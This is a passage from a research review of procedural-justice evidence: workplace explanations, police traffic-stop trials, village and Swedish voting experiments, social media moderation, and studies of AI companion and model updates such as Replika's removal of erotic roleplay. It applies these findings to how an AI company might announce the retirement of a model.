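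Employees supported the ban more if their supervisor had discussed it with them respectfully. The fairness of the procedure and the quality of the explanation did not independently predict support. This seems to contradict Greenberg's finding that information helped by itself. But each of the three correlated with support when taken alone, at 0.51 for respect, 0.41 for explanation and 0.38 for procedure. Supervisors who explained things well also tended to be respectful, and a sample of 113 is too small to separate such closely related qualities reliably.

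Few of these employees had much to lose from the smoking ban. Only about one in eight seems to have smoked, since the employees averaged 0.67 packs a week and the smokers among those surveyed averaged 5.4. The employees rated the ban's benefit to themselves at an average of 4.13 out of 5. Most people in the hospital study therefore welcomed the ban, and Greenberg would expect the explanation to matter least to such people.

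Rodell and Colquitt also found that employees who thought their supervisor was generally fair expected fair treatment over the ban, and that those expectations predicted how fairly they felt treated months later. The link between expected and experienced respect was stronger among employees who felt uncertain about the ban or thought it would be bad for them. A company's earlier conduct may therefore affect how users receive even a carefully written announcement.

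Drug testing at work is another restriction that employers defend on safety grounds. In 1995 Cropanzano and Konovsky published a survey of 204 employees at a pathology laboratory that had introduced it. According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld, advance notice, a chance to comment and considerate treatment had more effect on how fair the tests seemed to employees who expected severe consequences from a positive result than to other employees. The tests' accuracy and the existence of a grievance procedure did not have a greater effect on this group. The result for accuracy is surprising, because people who could lose their jobs over a test had the most reason to care about it. Perhaps few employees could judge how accurate the tests were, whereas everyone knew whether the laboratory had warned them.

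### Excuses and justifications

An organization can defend an unwelcome decision with an excuse or a justification. When it gives an excuse, it admits that the result is bad but denies full responsibility for it. For example, OpenAI could say that it lacked the computing power to keep GPT-5.6 running. When an organization gives a justification, it accepts responsibility and argues that the decision was right. OpenAI could say that it was able to keep the model but had found that the model harmed some users. In terms of Folger and Cropanzano's theory of blame, an excuse addresses whether the company could have acted differently, and a justification addresses whether it should have.

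John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt pooled 54 independent samples in *To justify or excuse?* (2003). Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. In its report on the research, the trade publication PLANSPONSOR said that excuses generally worked better than justifications, provided people could believe the circumstances the managers cited.

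This conflicts with Farthing's two laboratory studies, in which the decision-maker's freedom to act otherwise had little effect on anger. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt's result deserves more weight because it comes from many more samples, though an average over studies of very different decisions may not apply to any particular decision. Real explanations often combine excuses and justifications. The president at Greenberg's Plant A blamed the lost contracts, which was an excuse, and then argued that a pay cut was better than layoffs, which was a justification.

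Chatbot subscribers are customers, and research on customers suggests that the advantage of excuses is more conditional. *Explanations*, a study of how companies recover from service failures, found that customers were more satisfied after an excuse or an apology than after a justification, but only if they thought the explanation was good. The amount of compensation and the size of the failure also mattered.

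A company that withdraws a model for safety reasons usually can't honestly excuse the decision by claiming it had no choice, and users will know this if developers can still buy access to the model. A weak excuse can also be worse than no explanation. But the smoking-ban experiment shows that a justification can work well. The company told workers why it needed the ban, without pretending it had no choice, and acknowledged the hardship the ban would cause them. The heaviest smokers responded most. A lab can likewise say that it knows people will miss the model, without denying that the decision was its own.

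### Exceptions to the pattern

The evidence that procedure matters most after a bad outcome is less uniform than a count of 45 samples suggests. Some of the studies that Brockner and Wiesenfeld list in its favor support it only in part. In 1993, Linda Trevino studied 79 employees whose supervisors had disciplined them and found 5 significant interactions out of a possible 18. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, chance alone would produce about one, so some effect probably existed, but the other 13 combinations of procedure and outcome measure showed no reliable sign of it. The simulated trial of 1974 showed no interaction on any of its main measures. The students liked having their own lawyer, but this did not matter reliably more to those who lost than to those who won.

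A few studies found the opposite, with the outcome mattering more when the procedure was fair, especially when researchers asked people how they felt about themselves. Schroth and Shah, for example, gave 61 undergraduates a test of managerial skill and told them whether a recruiter would have hired them. The result affected their self-esteem more when the selection procedure was fair. A rejected applicant can blame a careless process, but a careful one suggests that the employer was right. *High procedural fairness* (2002) found both patterns in one study, so a fair procedure can make people think better of the decision-maker and worse of themselves.

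This could matter a great deal when a company restricts one person's account after reviewing their conversations. If a careful review concludes that someone is too distressed to use a companion feature, that might hurt them more than an arbitrary limit would. It would matter little when a company retires a model, because that decision doesn't reflect on the people who used it.

Rodell and Colquitt cite a 2006 study in which Fedor, Caldwell and Herold measured whether employees actively helped a change at work succeed, for example by persuading colleagues to support it. Overall, handling the change more fairly did not significantly increase this help, though fairness mattered more when the change was large. A good procedure may do more to prevent sabotage and resignations than to win enthusiastic support.

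### One announcement at one employer

Most of these studies follow people through a single decision. The workers at Plants A and B knew that their pay would return to normal after ten weeks, and it did. Model retirements are permanent, and a regular ChatGPT user can go through several in a year. Folger's boys faced a series of decisions, but in a laboratory with a manager they would never meet again. None of the studies described here compared groups given fair and unfair procedures through several real losses, so they don't show whether the benefit of fairness lasts, accumulates or wears off.

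The results of a study within one firm also reflect that firm's history. The president of Greenberg's company told workers that he thought of them all as family. Workers at a plant with a recent strike might have laughed at the same speech. The hospital's employees likewise had years of experience with their supervisors. Only 11 percent of those invited answered the first survey, and employees who already distrusted management may have been among those who ignored it.

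Employees also lose more by leaving than subscribers do. Twelve people gave up their wages after the inadequate explanation at Plant B, which suggests strong feelings. A subscriber who cancels ChatGPT saves money and can come back next month. A poor explanation might therefore drive away more customers than employees, or fewer if most subscribers never read the announcement, and workplace data cannot show which is more likely.

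Plant A's explanation took an hour and a half of the president's time for 64 workers, most of it spent answering their questions, although Greenberg called explanation a "totally free" way of reducing theft. An AI company would have to replace that meeting with a web page. The hospital announced its smoking ban in writing, through memos, emails and notices in pay envelopes. But how respectfully employees' own supervisors had talked about the ban predicted support for it three months later, and ChatGPT users have no one in that role.

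## Field trials in policing, politics and online moderation

Researchers have also tested fair procedures outside the workplace, in policing, local government and social media, sometimes on thousands of people at once.

### Tyler's Chicago panel

The idea that fair treatment makes people obey the law rests largely on Tyler's study of Chicago. Hamilton (1991) reports in *Understanding Legal Compliance* that Tyler interviewed 1,575 randomly chosen residents by telephone in the spring of 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate reported obeying the law more, and people who thought the procedures were fair were more likely to regard the police and courts as legitimate. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler compared legitimacy with people's moral views and their estimates of the risk of breaking the law. Both legitimacy and morality influenced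 compliance.

If the same is true of AI companies, a user who thinks OpenAI handled the end of GPT-5.6 fairly should be more willing to respect its other rules. But Tyler did not control how the police treated anyone, so the correlation has other possible explanations. Trinkner et al. (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, describe the problem of reverse causality. A driver who already respects the police may think a brusque officer is just busy, in which case legitimacy produces the perception of fairness. Or people who break the law may come to think badly of the police to excuse themselves. Upbringing could also affect perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance. Similarly, a devoted ChatGPT user might call a retirement notice fair and keep subscribing, even if the notice had no effect on that decision.

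The second round of interviews helps because it let Tyler control for what people thought of the police before their latest encounter. But only 291 of the people he reinterviewed had been through an encounter in which they had something at stake. Hamilton warns that several causal models can fit such data equally well, and that the repeat-interview results most need replication. The safest way to establish causation is to choose at random who gets the fairer treatment.

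### Roadside stops in Queensland and Scotland

*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports the first large trial of this kind, which took place in Queensland, Australia, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to the usual procedure or a longer script. The usual test took less than 20 seconds. Officers using the script told drivers that the police had stopped them at random, explained why drunk driving worried them, asked for suggestions about preventing crime, and thanked them.

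Drivers who heard the script were 0.18 standard deviations more satisfied with the police. An effect that size would put the average driver who heard the script above about 57 percent of those who did not, compared with 50 percent if the script had no effect. The script also increased drivers' self-reported compliance with the officer's instructions, but by only 0.07 standard deviations.

More drivers in the script group also said the stop had changed their views of the police, 17.4 percent against 12.5 percent. But CrimeSolutions' *Queensland (Australia) Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, an assessment for the US Department of Justice, notes that the question covered only whether drivers' views had changed, not how, so some may have come to like the police less. Only 13.2 percent of drivers returned the questionnaire, and drivers annoyed by the longer stop may have thrown theirs away.

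The stops were also a weak test of whether fairness makes bad news acceptable, because most drivers lost only a minute or so and those under the alcohol limit could drive on. The researchers did not separately analyze drivers who failed the alcohol test. If procedure matters most after a bad result, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld found, the effect on those drivers could have been larger.

Even this short script took a lot of police time. In a pilot, Mazerolle and colleagues found that 300 scripted conversations filled a four-hour shift and tired the officers. Partly for that reason, they gave questionnaires to 300 drivers at each operation that used the script and to 400 at each of the others.

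MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat the result in Scotland. They matched the country's 20 road policing units in pairs and randomly chose which units would try the new approach during a winter road safety campaign. Officers in those units carried a card listing points to cover and gave drivers a leaflet that thanked them, explained the campaign and invited their views. Drivers answered questionnaires before and after the change.

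The test was a difference in differences:

effect = (change in the trial units) − (change in the other units)

Drivers' opinions of their stops improved in the other units but not in the trial units, so the estimated effects on how fair drivers found the stop and how satisfied they were with it were negative. Both effects were significant only at the 10 percent level, which is weak evidence of harm. The intervention had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on their legitimacy, though all seven estimates were negative.

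Scottish officers had less room to improve. Scottish law does not allow random breath tests, so officers already had to explain each stop, and many worked hard to put nervous drivers at ease. At least 80 percent of drivers gave positive answers to every question about the stop. MacQueen and Bradford suggest that the extra points may have made conversations longer or more scripted. The leaflet alone probably does not explain the result, because the 20 drivers in the trial units who could not remember receiving one tended to be even more negative.

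Only 6.6 percent of drivers returned a questionnaire, and 176 of the respondents had experienced the new approach. So the trial is better evidence that fair treatment doesn't reliably help than that it does harm. In a later paper, *Where did it all go wrong?* (2017), MacQueen and Bradford attributed the result partly to "implementation failure." Their presentation *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial* also mentions problems with police culture and with how fairly the force treated its own officers. Scotland had merged eight regional forces into one only months before the trial.

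The two trials suggest that an AI company would gain most from improving a very poor procedure. Someone whose favorite model disappears without notice or explanation is more like the Queensland drivers. A company that already gives clear notice might gain nothing from adding a long statement about how much it values its users, and the statement could annoy them.

### Training officers for crime hot spots

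In both roadside trials, drivers gave their opinions after a single encounter with the police. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested whether nine months of fairer policing would change opinions across a whole street. They randomly assigned 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, half to officers with five days of training in fair treatment and half to officers with a half-day course on policing high-crime places. The trial involved only 28 officers.

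Observers rode along with officers and recorded 508 interactions, without knowing which officers had received the longer training. Officers with the longer training scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on fair treatment and were disrespectful much less often. They also made over 60 percent fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their streets fell by 14 percent relative to the other streets during the trial, though residents' calls to the police about crime did not differ significantly.

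Residents' views of the police changed less than the officers' behavior did.

| Residents' opinion of the police | Effect of the training, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| They treat people fairly | 0.10 (not significant) |
| They are legitimate on this street | −0.11 (not significant) |
| They are legitimate in this city | 0.11 (not significant) |
| They harass or mistreat people on this street | −0.47 |
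| They use too much force on this street | −0.34 |

Residents of the streets with trained officers were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used too much force. But they did not regard the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the theory that fair policing produces legitimacy.

The trial could not have reliably detected an effect smaller than about 0.2, so a small gain in legitimacy remains possible. Other officers provided around half of the policing on these streets, and many residents may never have spoken to a trained one. The result for force is less secure than it looks, because it would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in a test that allowed for an effect in either direction. The trained officers also made far fewer arrests, so residents may have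 reacted to that as well as to the officers' manners.

If a company improves its procedures, users might similarly stop saying that it treats them with contempt, but be no more convinced that it has the right to choose their model.

Canales et al. (2025), in *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, report a newer and much larger trial of training, with 1,854 officers in Mexico City. They found positive effects on every part of the procedural justice model that they measured, covering officers' views of policing and their behavior in the field. Large organizations can evidently teach their staff to treat people more fairly, but this does not establish that the public then becomes more willing to accept unwelcome decisions.

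### The dispute over causation

By the time of the Scottish trial, many police reformers considered the link between fairness and obedience established. Tyler (2015) argued that legitimacy promotes compliance and cooperation at least as well as fear of punishment does, and that procedural justice gives authorities "a clear road map" to public trust.

In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that nobody had shown that reforms to make policing fairer led people to obey the law more. To justify the reforms, researchers would need evidence that a policy made officers behave more fairly, that people noticed and thought the police more legitimate as a result, and that they then broke fewer laws. Most studies had only asked people how fair the police seemed and whether they themselves obeyed the law. *The limits of procedural justice* similarly argues that three decades of research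 have convincingly linked perceived fairness to legitimacy, but offer little evidence that deliberate efforts to be fair would substantially increase cooperation.

Tyler largely agreed that policing had too few experiments, as Trinkner et al. note. But he argued that experiments in other settings, together with the surveys, justified going ahead with reform. Nagin and Telep answered that policymakers should be told plainly how weak the evidence was. By then, the two sides disagreed more about how much proof a police chief should wait for than about the findings.

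Nagin and Telep raise objections in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020) that more experiments would not fully answer. They argue that people's views of the police come from a lifetime of family, community and historical influences, and that one or two encounters can do little to change them. They also doubt that politeness prevents theft or violence, because almost everyone already accepts the laws against these crimes. But they see encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes and that community policing improves public opinion, and they think fair treatment is worth having for its own sake.

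The argument about lifelong influences is weaker for AI companies. Users did not grow up hearing family stories about OpenAI, and most have formed their opinion of it within a few years. How a company handles a single model retirement could therefore affect users' trust more than a single traffic stop affects trust in the police. However, users also have settled opinions about technology companies in general, which could be just as hard to change.

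Researchers have tried to settle the causal question with vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented encounters. They can randomly vary whether the officer in the story is fair, but this may also change what readers assume about the rest of the encounter. Someone who reads about a polite officer might assume the driver had done nothing wrong, and approve of the stop for that reason. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* raises the general problem that the effect may work partly through something other than the mechanism the theory proposes.

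Posch's *Procedural justice theory* is more favorable to Tyler. Posch reanalyzed the Scottish trial along with several online experiments and concluded that perceived fairness is central to how police contact affects police legitimacy. The trial's poor result is compatible with this conclusion. If the card and leaflet made stops seem less fair, then fairness mattered and the police failed to produce it.

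### A village vote in Indonesia

Political decisions resemble model retirements more closely than traffic stops do, because a single choice applies to everyone. The most encouraging evidence comes from Olken's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), which studied 49 Indonesian villages choosing projects, such as roads and water supplies, to propose for funding. In some villages, chosen at random, all adults could vote on the proposals. In the others, representatives decided at meetings that about 48 people attended, out of an average population of 2,200. Turnout at the votes was 79 percent, so roughly twenty times as many villagers took part as in the meetings.

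Each village chose one general project and one that only women could propose and select. Voting did not change the type of general project, and its effects on the project's location canceled out. But villagers who could vote were much more satisfied with the chosen project and the program, thought the choice was fairer, and were more willing to contribute labor or materials. This remained true after Olken accounted for how well the project matched each person's preferences. Voting did change the women's projects somewhat, shifting them to poorer parts of the village.

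Olken concluded that taking part was itself the main reason satisfaction rose. Village leaders could also have raised satisfaction by placating the losers with favors. Lobbying did increase, and Olken heard of at least one such deal, but he found no systematic evidence of them.

### Winners and losers in Sweden

Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) reached a much less hopeful conclusion from 28 experiments in Sweden. In most of them, people read about a decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and learned whether voters, politicians or experts had made it. In nine others, the researchers gave high school classes about $290 on average to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. They varied how each class decided, then asked the students how fair the decision was and how willing they were to accept it.

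Getting the result they preferred increased people's acceptance of a decision about twice as much as having a direct vote instead of a decision by experts or representatives. A direct vote is probably the strongest procedure a government can offer. Whether experts or elected politicians decided rarely made any difference. The last experiment asked 1,001 randomly selected Swedish adults about a local ban on begging, a live political issue. Agreeing with the result had a large effect on whether they would accept it, but deciding by referendum had no significant overall effect.

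The same experiments also show why surveys can make procedures look so powerful. Suppose that acceptance, perceived fairness, the procedure and the outcome all run from 0 to 1, and that:

- a fair procedure raises perceived fairness by *p*;
- a good outcome raises perceived fairness by *q*;
- perceived fairness raises acceptance by *f* for each full point;
- a good outcome also raises acceptance directly by *r*.

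The total effect on acceptance is then *pf* for the procedure and *qf* + *r* for the outcome. With the invented values *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.2, *f* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, perceived fairness is closely linked to acceptance (*f* = 0.5). But changing the procedure raises acceptance by only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, while changing the outcome raises it by 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.3.

In the Swedish experiments, perceived fairness increased acceptance every time. But in 25 of the 27 main experiments, people also judged the same procedure fairer when they won, while the procedure itself significantly affected perceived fairness in only 19. If OpenAI surveyed its users after retiring a model, many might call the retirement unfair simply because they had lost the model. So even if the users who called it fair also accepted it, a consultation might not win over the rest.

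Some procedures that sound important had no reliable effect even on perceived fairness. Letting a class discuss the question before a direct vote did not make the decision seem significantly fairer, perhaps because the students already had a vote. Other manipulations, such as a calm debate instead of a spiteful one, also had no reliable effect.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The Swedish and Indonesian results conflict less than they first appear to. Olken randomly varied the procedure but not the outcome, so he could not compare their effects. Voting could have a large effect and still matter less than getting the project one wanted.

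The stakes also differed. Most Indonesian villagers stood to gain something from a road or a water supply, and those whose favorite project lost were no worse off. The Swedish experiments divided people into clear winners and losers over issues such as religious symbols, and users who lose a model are more like the Swedish losers. Olken also surveyed villagers before anyone knew whether their village's project would be funded, and only 12 of the 49 general projects eventually were. Even after a well-run vote, villagers might have reported a different level of satisfaction once they learned that their project would not be built.

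Olken also compared two procedures that differed more than the Swedish ones. In the villages without a vote, a few dozen people, many of them officials and neighborhood leaders, decided for everyone. Villagers also remembered decades of rule under President Soeharto, when the state vetted candidates for village head. The Swedes were choosing between a referendum and an elected council, and most of them probably considered both acceptable. The same difference in starting points could explain why the police script worked in Queensland but not in Scotland.

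Finally, Olken asked whether people were satisfied, thought the choice was fair and would contribute, whereas Esaiasson and colleagues asked whether people would accept and comply with a decision. A user could be pleased that OpenAI had held a vote on GPT-5.6 and still refuse to accept the model's withdrawal.

How much an issue matters to people may also affect the result, but researchers disagree about the direction. Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist found in surveys in Switzerland and the United States that procedures made no difference when people considered an issue important. Towfigh, Goerg and colleagues (2016) tested German voters with vignettes in *Do direct-democratic procedures lead to higher acceptance than political representation?* and argue almost the opposite. They say that voters want direct control over decisions that touch their core interests, and accept less important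 ones equally well however politicians reach them. For an AI company, consultation would do least for the users most attached to a model if Earle and Siegrist's result applied, and most for them if the German one did.

Kwok Leung, Kwok-Kit Tong and Allan Lind have suggested that procedures matter less when a decision affects everyone than when an authority rules on one person's case. Most of the older research concerns individual cases, such as a court hearing or a building permit, so it should apply better to a company suspending one user's account than to a company retiring a model for everyone. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures might still build trust in an authority over many years, a possibility their experiments did not test.

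### Removed posts on Reddit and Facebook

Social media companies resemble AI companies more than governments do. They make rules for millions of customers, enforce them partly with software, and seldom speak to anyone in person. Facebook let users vote on its policies for a few years.

Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert (2019) studied 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts that break a community's rules and only sometimes explain why. When moderators explained a removal, they were less likely to remove that user's later posts. Explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from automated accounts, which is encouraging for a company too large to write to each user personally.

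However, moderators chose which removals to explain, so communities that explained more may have differed in other ways. People also learn the rule from an explanation, and someone who learns that a community bans memes can stop posting them without thinking the ban is fair. Chatbot users could learn from an explanation of a safety restriction in the same way.

Jhaver and three colleagues also surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of their posts being removed. Only 18 percent agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37 percent did not understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to consider posting again. In a later study, Jhaver and two other colleagues found that users who saw explanations of other people's removals later posted more than similar users who did not. A public explanation may therefore affect many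 more people than the user whose post was removed.

Tyler, Matthew Katsaros and colleagues (2021) studied Facebook users whose posts the company had removed for breaking its rules. Those who thought the process was fair broke the rules less often afterward. The study improves on the Chicago interviews by examining later behavior on the platform, but it still doesn't establish that perceived fairness caused the difference, because people who broke a rule by accident may both find the process fair and be unlikely to break the rule again.

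Christina Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions, randomly attributing each to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although the researchers had reason to expect the jury to do best because it is independent and represents ordinary users. As in Sweden, whether people agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. An AI company might therefore gain more from asking outside experts to review a disputed safety change than from letting users decide, though neither would win over most of those who think the change is wrong.

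### How strong the effect is

For an authority that already treats people tolerably, a better procedure probably improves opinions of a particular decision by 0 to 0.2 standard deviations. If half of a model's users would accept its retirement after a bare notice, a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations would raise that share to roughly 54 to 58 percent. The estimate is rough because it relies on the Queensland trial, where most people lost very little from the decision.

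The effect can be much larger when people who had almost no say get a real vote, as in Indonesia, or when an authority stops treating people with open disrespect. Effects on legitimacy are harder to find. The Scottish and American trials found no statistically significant effect, although they could have missed a small one.

The outcome usually matters more than the procedure. In the formula *A* = *a* + *bO* + *cP* − *dOP*, the Swedish results suggest that *c*, the gain from a fair procedure, is at most about half of *b*, the gain from a good outcome. If so, even a vote would close only about half of the gap in acceptance between users who lose a model and users who keep it, and an ordinary consultation would probably close much less.

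## Experiments on changes to AI systems

None of those trials involved an AI system. Researchers have also run experiments on changes to chatbots and other AI tools, but most measure whether people trust the system's answers, not whether they accept a company's decision to change it.

### Replika removes erotic roleplay

An early unpopular update was to Replika, an app in which people talk to an AI companion that can act as their friend, partner or spouse. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Replika's developer, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a feature for paying subscribers, in all countries, and companions that used to flirt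 now replied "let's change the subject."

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Luka did not alert users beforehand, and that many were unsure why the feature was gone or whether it would return. Moderators of Replika's forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24 Luka partly reversed the change. Only people who had signed up before February 1 could restore their old companion, and the chief executive promised to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were."

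De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote in these forums in January and February 2023. Software classified each post as positive, negative or neutral.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning a refund (total) | 3 | 321 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems (total) | 4 | 63 |

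Negative posts rose sixfold, partly because people posted four times as much overall. Their share of all posts rose from about 25 to 38 percent. Two comparisons suggest that the Replika update caused the increase in negativity. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after February 3, 2023, but fell by 1 point after the same date in 2022. It also fell by 4 points after another Replika update, in June 2023. So neither the time of year nor the fact that there was an update is likely to explain the reaction.

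The software made mistakes. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labeled sad, they found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing their Replika altogether. The posts end in February, so they don't show whether the partial reversal calmed anyone. They also come from people who chose to write in a fan forum, a problem that also affects analyses of posts about GPT-4o.

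Users lost something they valued and got no warning, so the main difficulty in studying fair procedure here is separating their reactions to the two. The posts can't show how many users would have been less angry if Luka had explained the Italian order first.

### An option to restore the old companion

De Freitas and colleagues then tested in Study 4 whether the option to return to the original companion would have helped. They recruited 499 people from the survey site Prolific and analyzed the answers of the 320 who actually used companion apps. Participants imagined that the company had updated their app that day. For a random half, the companion thought and acted as before, while for the rest it had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Independently of that split, half of the participants also read that the company let users return to the original companion.

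Participants then answered six questions, two each on whether they would mourn the old companion, whether they valued the app less, and whether the companion was still the same one. The table shows average mourning on a 100-point scale.

| | No option to restore | Option to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for a companion that had become cold by 11.7 points, or about 23 percent. But it increased mourning by 7.7 points among people whose companion had not changed. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made these people suspect a hidden difference. Letting users undo a trivial update might worry them in the same way.

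Even with the option to get the old companion back immediately, people whose companion had turned cold mourned more than twice as much as those whose companion had stayed the same. The rejection may have hurt anyway. Some people may also have expected the company to withdraw the option later, since the scenario didn't specify how long it would last.

The experiment tested the effect of giving users a choice, but not of asking for their views or explaining the update. An option to restore the old model is a form of legacy access, so it improves the outcome and should reduce reactance, but it does not change the procedure. The result is a good argument for keeping old models available, but it provides little evidence on whether consulting users would help when an old model has to be withdrawn.

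Mourning is also different from rejecting a decision. A Replika user could grieve for a companion and still agree that Luka had to obey the regulator, or could think that Luka had cheated its subscribers without grieving. Study 4 did not measure whether participants thought the company was entitled to make the change.

The participants were also imagining a loss, and most had less at stake than the angriest Replika users. Over three-quarters had no subscription, and participants most often saw the companion as a friend. In an earlier survey by the same team, 120 Replika users rated how much they would mourn the loss of various things. The average was 64 out of 100 for Replika, 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet. Brockner and Wiesenfeld warn that a fair procedure does little to help some people, and users this attached may be among them.

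### Loss of identity

De Freitas and colleagues propose that people mourn after an update because they think the original companion no longer exists. Earlier research found that people give most weight to moral character and personality when judging identity, including when a relative has a disease such as dementia. A companion that becomes cold has lost part of its personality, so its user may feel that a stranger has taken its place. In another of the team's experiments, removing erotic roleplay or making the companion cold disrupted its identity more than removing its facial expressions.

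In Study 4, the researchers estimated that 31 points of the effect of coldness on mourning came through people's answers about identity. This estimate is less secure than the effect of coldness itself, because they randomly assigned the coldness but measured the sense of lost identity rather than assigning it. They also measured it on the same page as the questions about mourning, so a person who already felt sad about the companion might have been readier to agree that it was no longer the same.

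The team also came up with its explanation of how the option to restore works after seeing the data. It had expected people to see the cold companion as a different one, but to mourn the old one less because they could get it back. The answers suggested instead that the option made people less likely to see the companion as different. This explanation may be right, but it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

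Study 5 tested whether an improvement could cause the same problems. The analysis covered 302 companion users, who each imagined one of three updates. The first changed nothing. The second made the companion much better at understanding language. The third let it talk with over 8,000 other people at the same time, and it was now in love with over 600 of them.

| Imagined update | Loss of identity (out of 100) | Mourning (out of 100) |
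|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Better language | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| Many other users and lovers | 57.2 | 40.0 |

People agreed that both altered companions were technically more capable than the original, but they mourned the original more after either update than after no change. Someone attached to GPT-5.6 might similarly agree that GPT-6.2 is better and still miss the old model, in which case OpenAI would not win them over by publishing higher test scores.

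Lost identity also seems to be only part of the explanation. Better language raised the sense of lost identity by 27 points and mourning by 7.5, or about 0.28 points of mourning for each point of lost identity. At that rate, the third update should have produced mourning of about 25, but it produced 40. People presumably also minded sharing someone they loved, whether or not that someone had changed.

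If lost identity is the main cause of users' grief, giving reasons and consulting users may affect their anger rather than their grief. The experiment by Folger, Rosenfield and Robinson suggests that Luka might have avoided some of the anger by explaining the regulator's order, but its users might still have mourned.

### Telling users that a model has changed

Users are poor at detecting updates they are not told about. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), 252 people each ran eight searches for matching faces in a collection of American Civil War photographs. Each search used either an older or a newer facial recognition model, chosen at random, and participants were not told which. The older model returned 378 candidates on average and the newer one 20. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search.

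Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9 percent of the time, slightly below chance. They reported a change in 57 percent of cases where the model had changed and in 62 percent where it had not. Most searches used a new photograph, which made the comparison harder, and people who talk to one chatbot every day may do better. Still, a user's impression that a company has secretly altered a model is weak evidence that it has.

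The participants still rated the newer model as more accurate, at 34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. A silent update can therefore change people's opinion of a system without their knowing about the update.

Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a website for identifying these photographs. The site told them that a new model was available, without saying how it differed, and let them switch back and forth. Over two weeks and 100 photographs, they chose the new model 54 times, the old one 27 times and both together 19 times. They formed conflicting theories about how the two models worked. One user, for example, thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. Evidently, a notice that doesn't explain what has changed leaves people to guess. The study had no comparison group without a notice. Nobody lost the old model either, so the study doesn't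 show how users would have reacted to its removal.

An update notice can increase trust when the previous version was bad. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, asked 300 people to judge an AI's labels for shapes or animals. The AI was right 80 percent of the time at first, then 20 percent, then 80 percent again. Before its accuracy recovered, different groups read an apology, a denial of blame, a promise to do better, a notice that the model had been updated, or nothing.

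The update notice worked best, raising trust by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale compared with no message and leaving it higher than before the errors. An apology came second, and a denial did worst. Accuracy recovered equally in every group, so the messages must have caused the differences in trust. No real update had taken place, however, which suggests that a company could gain trust by announcing an improvement it had not made.

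Pareek and colleagues measured trust in the AI, and their participants had good reason to want a new version. Fans of GPT-5.6, by contrast, like the model they have, so hearing that it has been "updated" is bad news for them.

Companies can also show users what has changed. In an experiment reported in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a software agent to collect colored balls and avoid lava in a simple game. After each of five rounds of corrections, the researchers offered them an updated agent, which could be better or worse than the old one. One group got only a text notice. The other three groups watched the old and new agents play side by side, one on the board where they had just corrected the agent, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

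When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the biggest difference made the correct choice 73 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for people who saw the board they had just worked on. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations. An AI company could easily mislead users with real but unrepresentative before-and-after examples, since people seem to like them as much as informative ones.

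The comparison with the text notice is less clear, because people who received the notice could not reject an update. Those who watched the most informative demonstration ended up with better agents than the notice group and rated them more highly, but they had more choice as well as more information. Solomon and colleagues measured how well people judged performance and whether they would let the agent play for money, but did not test whether people would accept an update that somebody else had imposed.

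### Letting users correct the system

The closest equivalent to voice in these experiments is feedback that people believe the system will use. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested this with 107 people who checked whether software had correctly found the faces in 90 photographs. Some believed the system would learn from their answers between rounds, while others believed their answers would only go to the researchers for quality control. In fact, everyone saw the same results, which were 80 percent accurate throughout.

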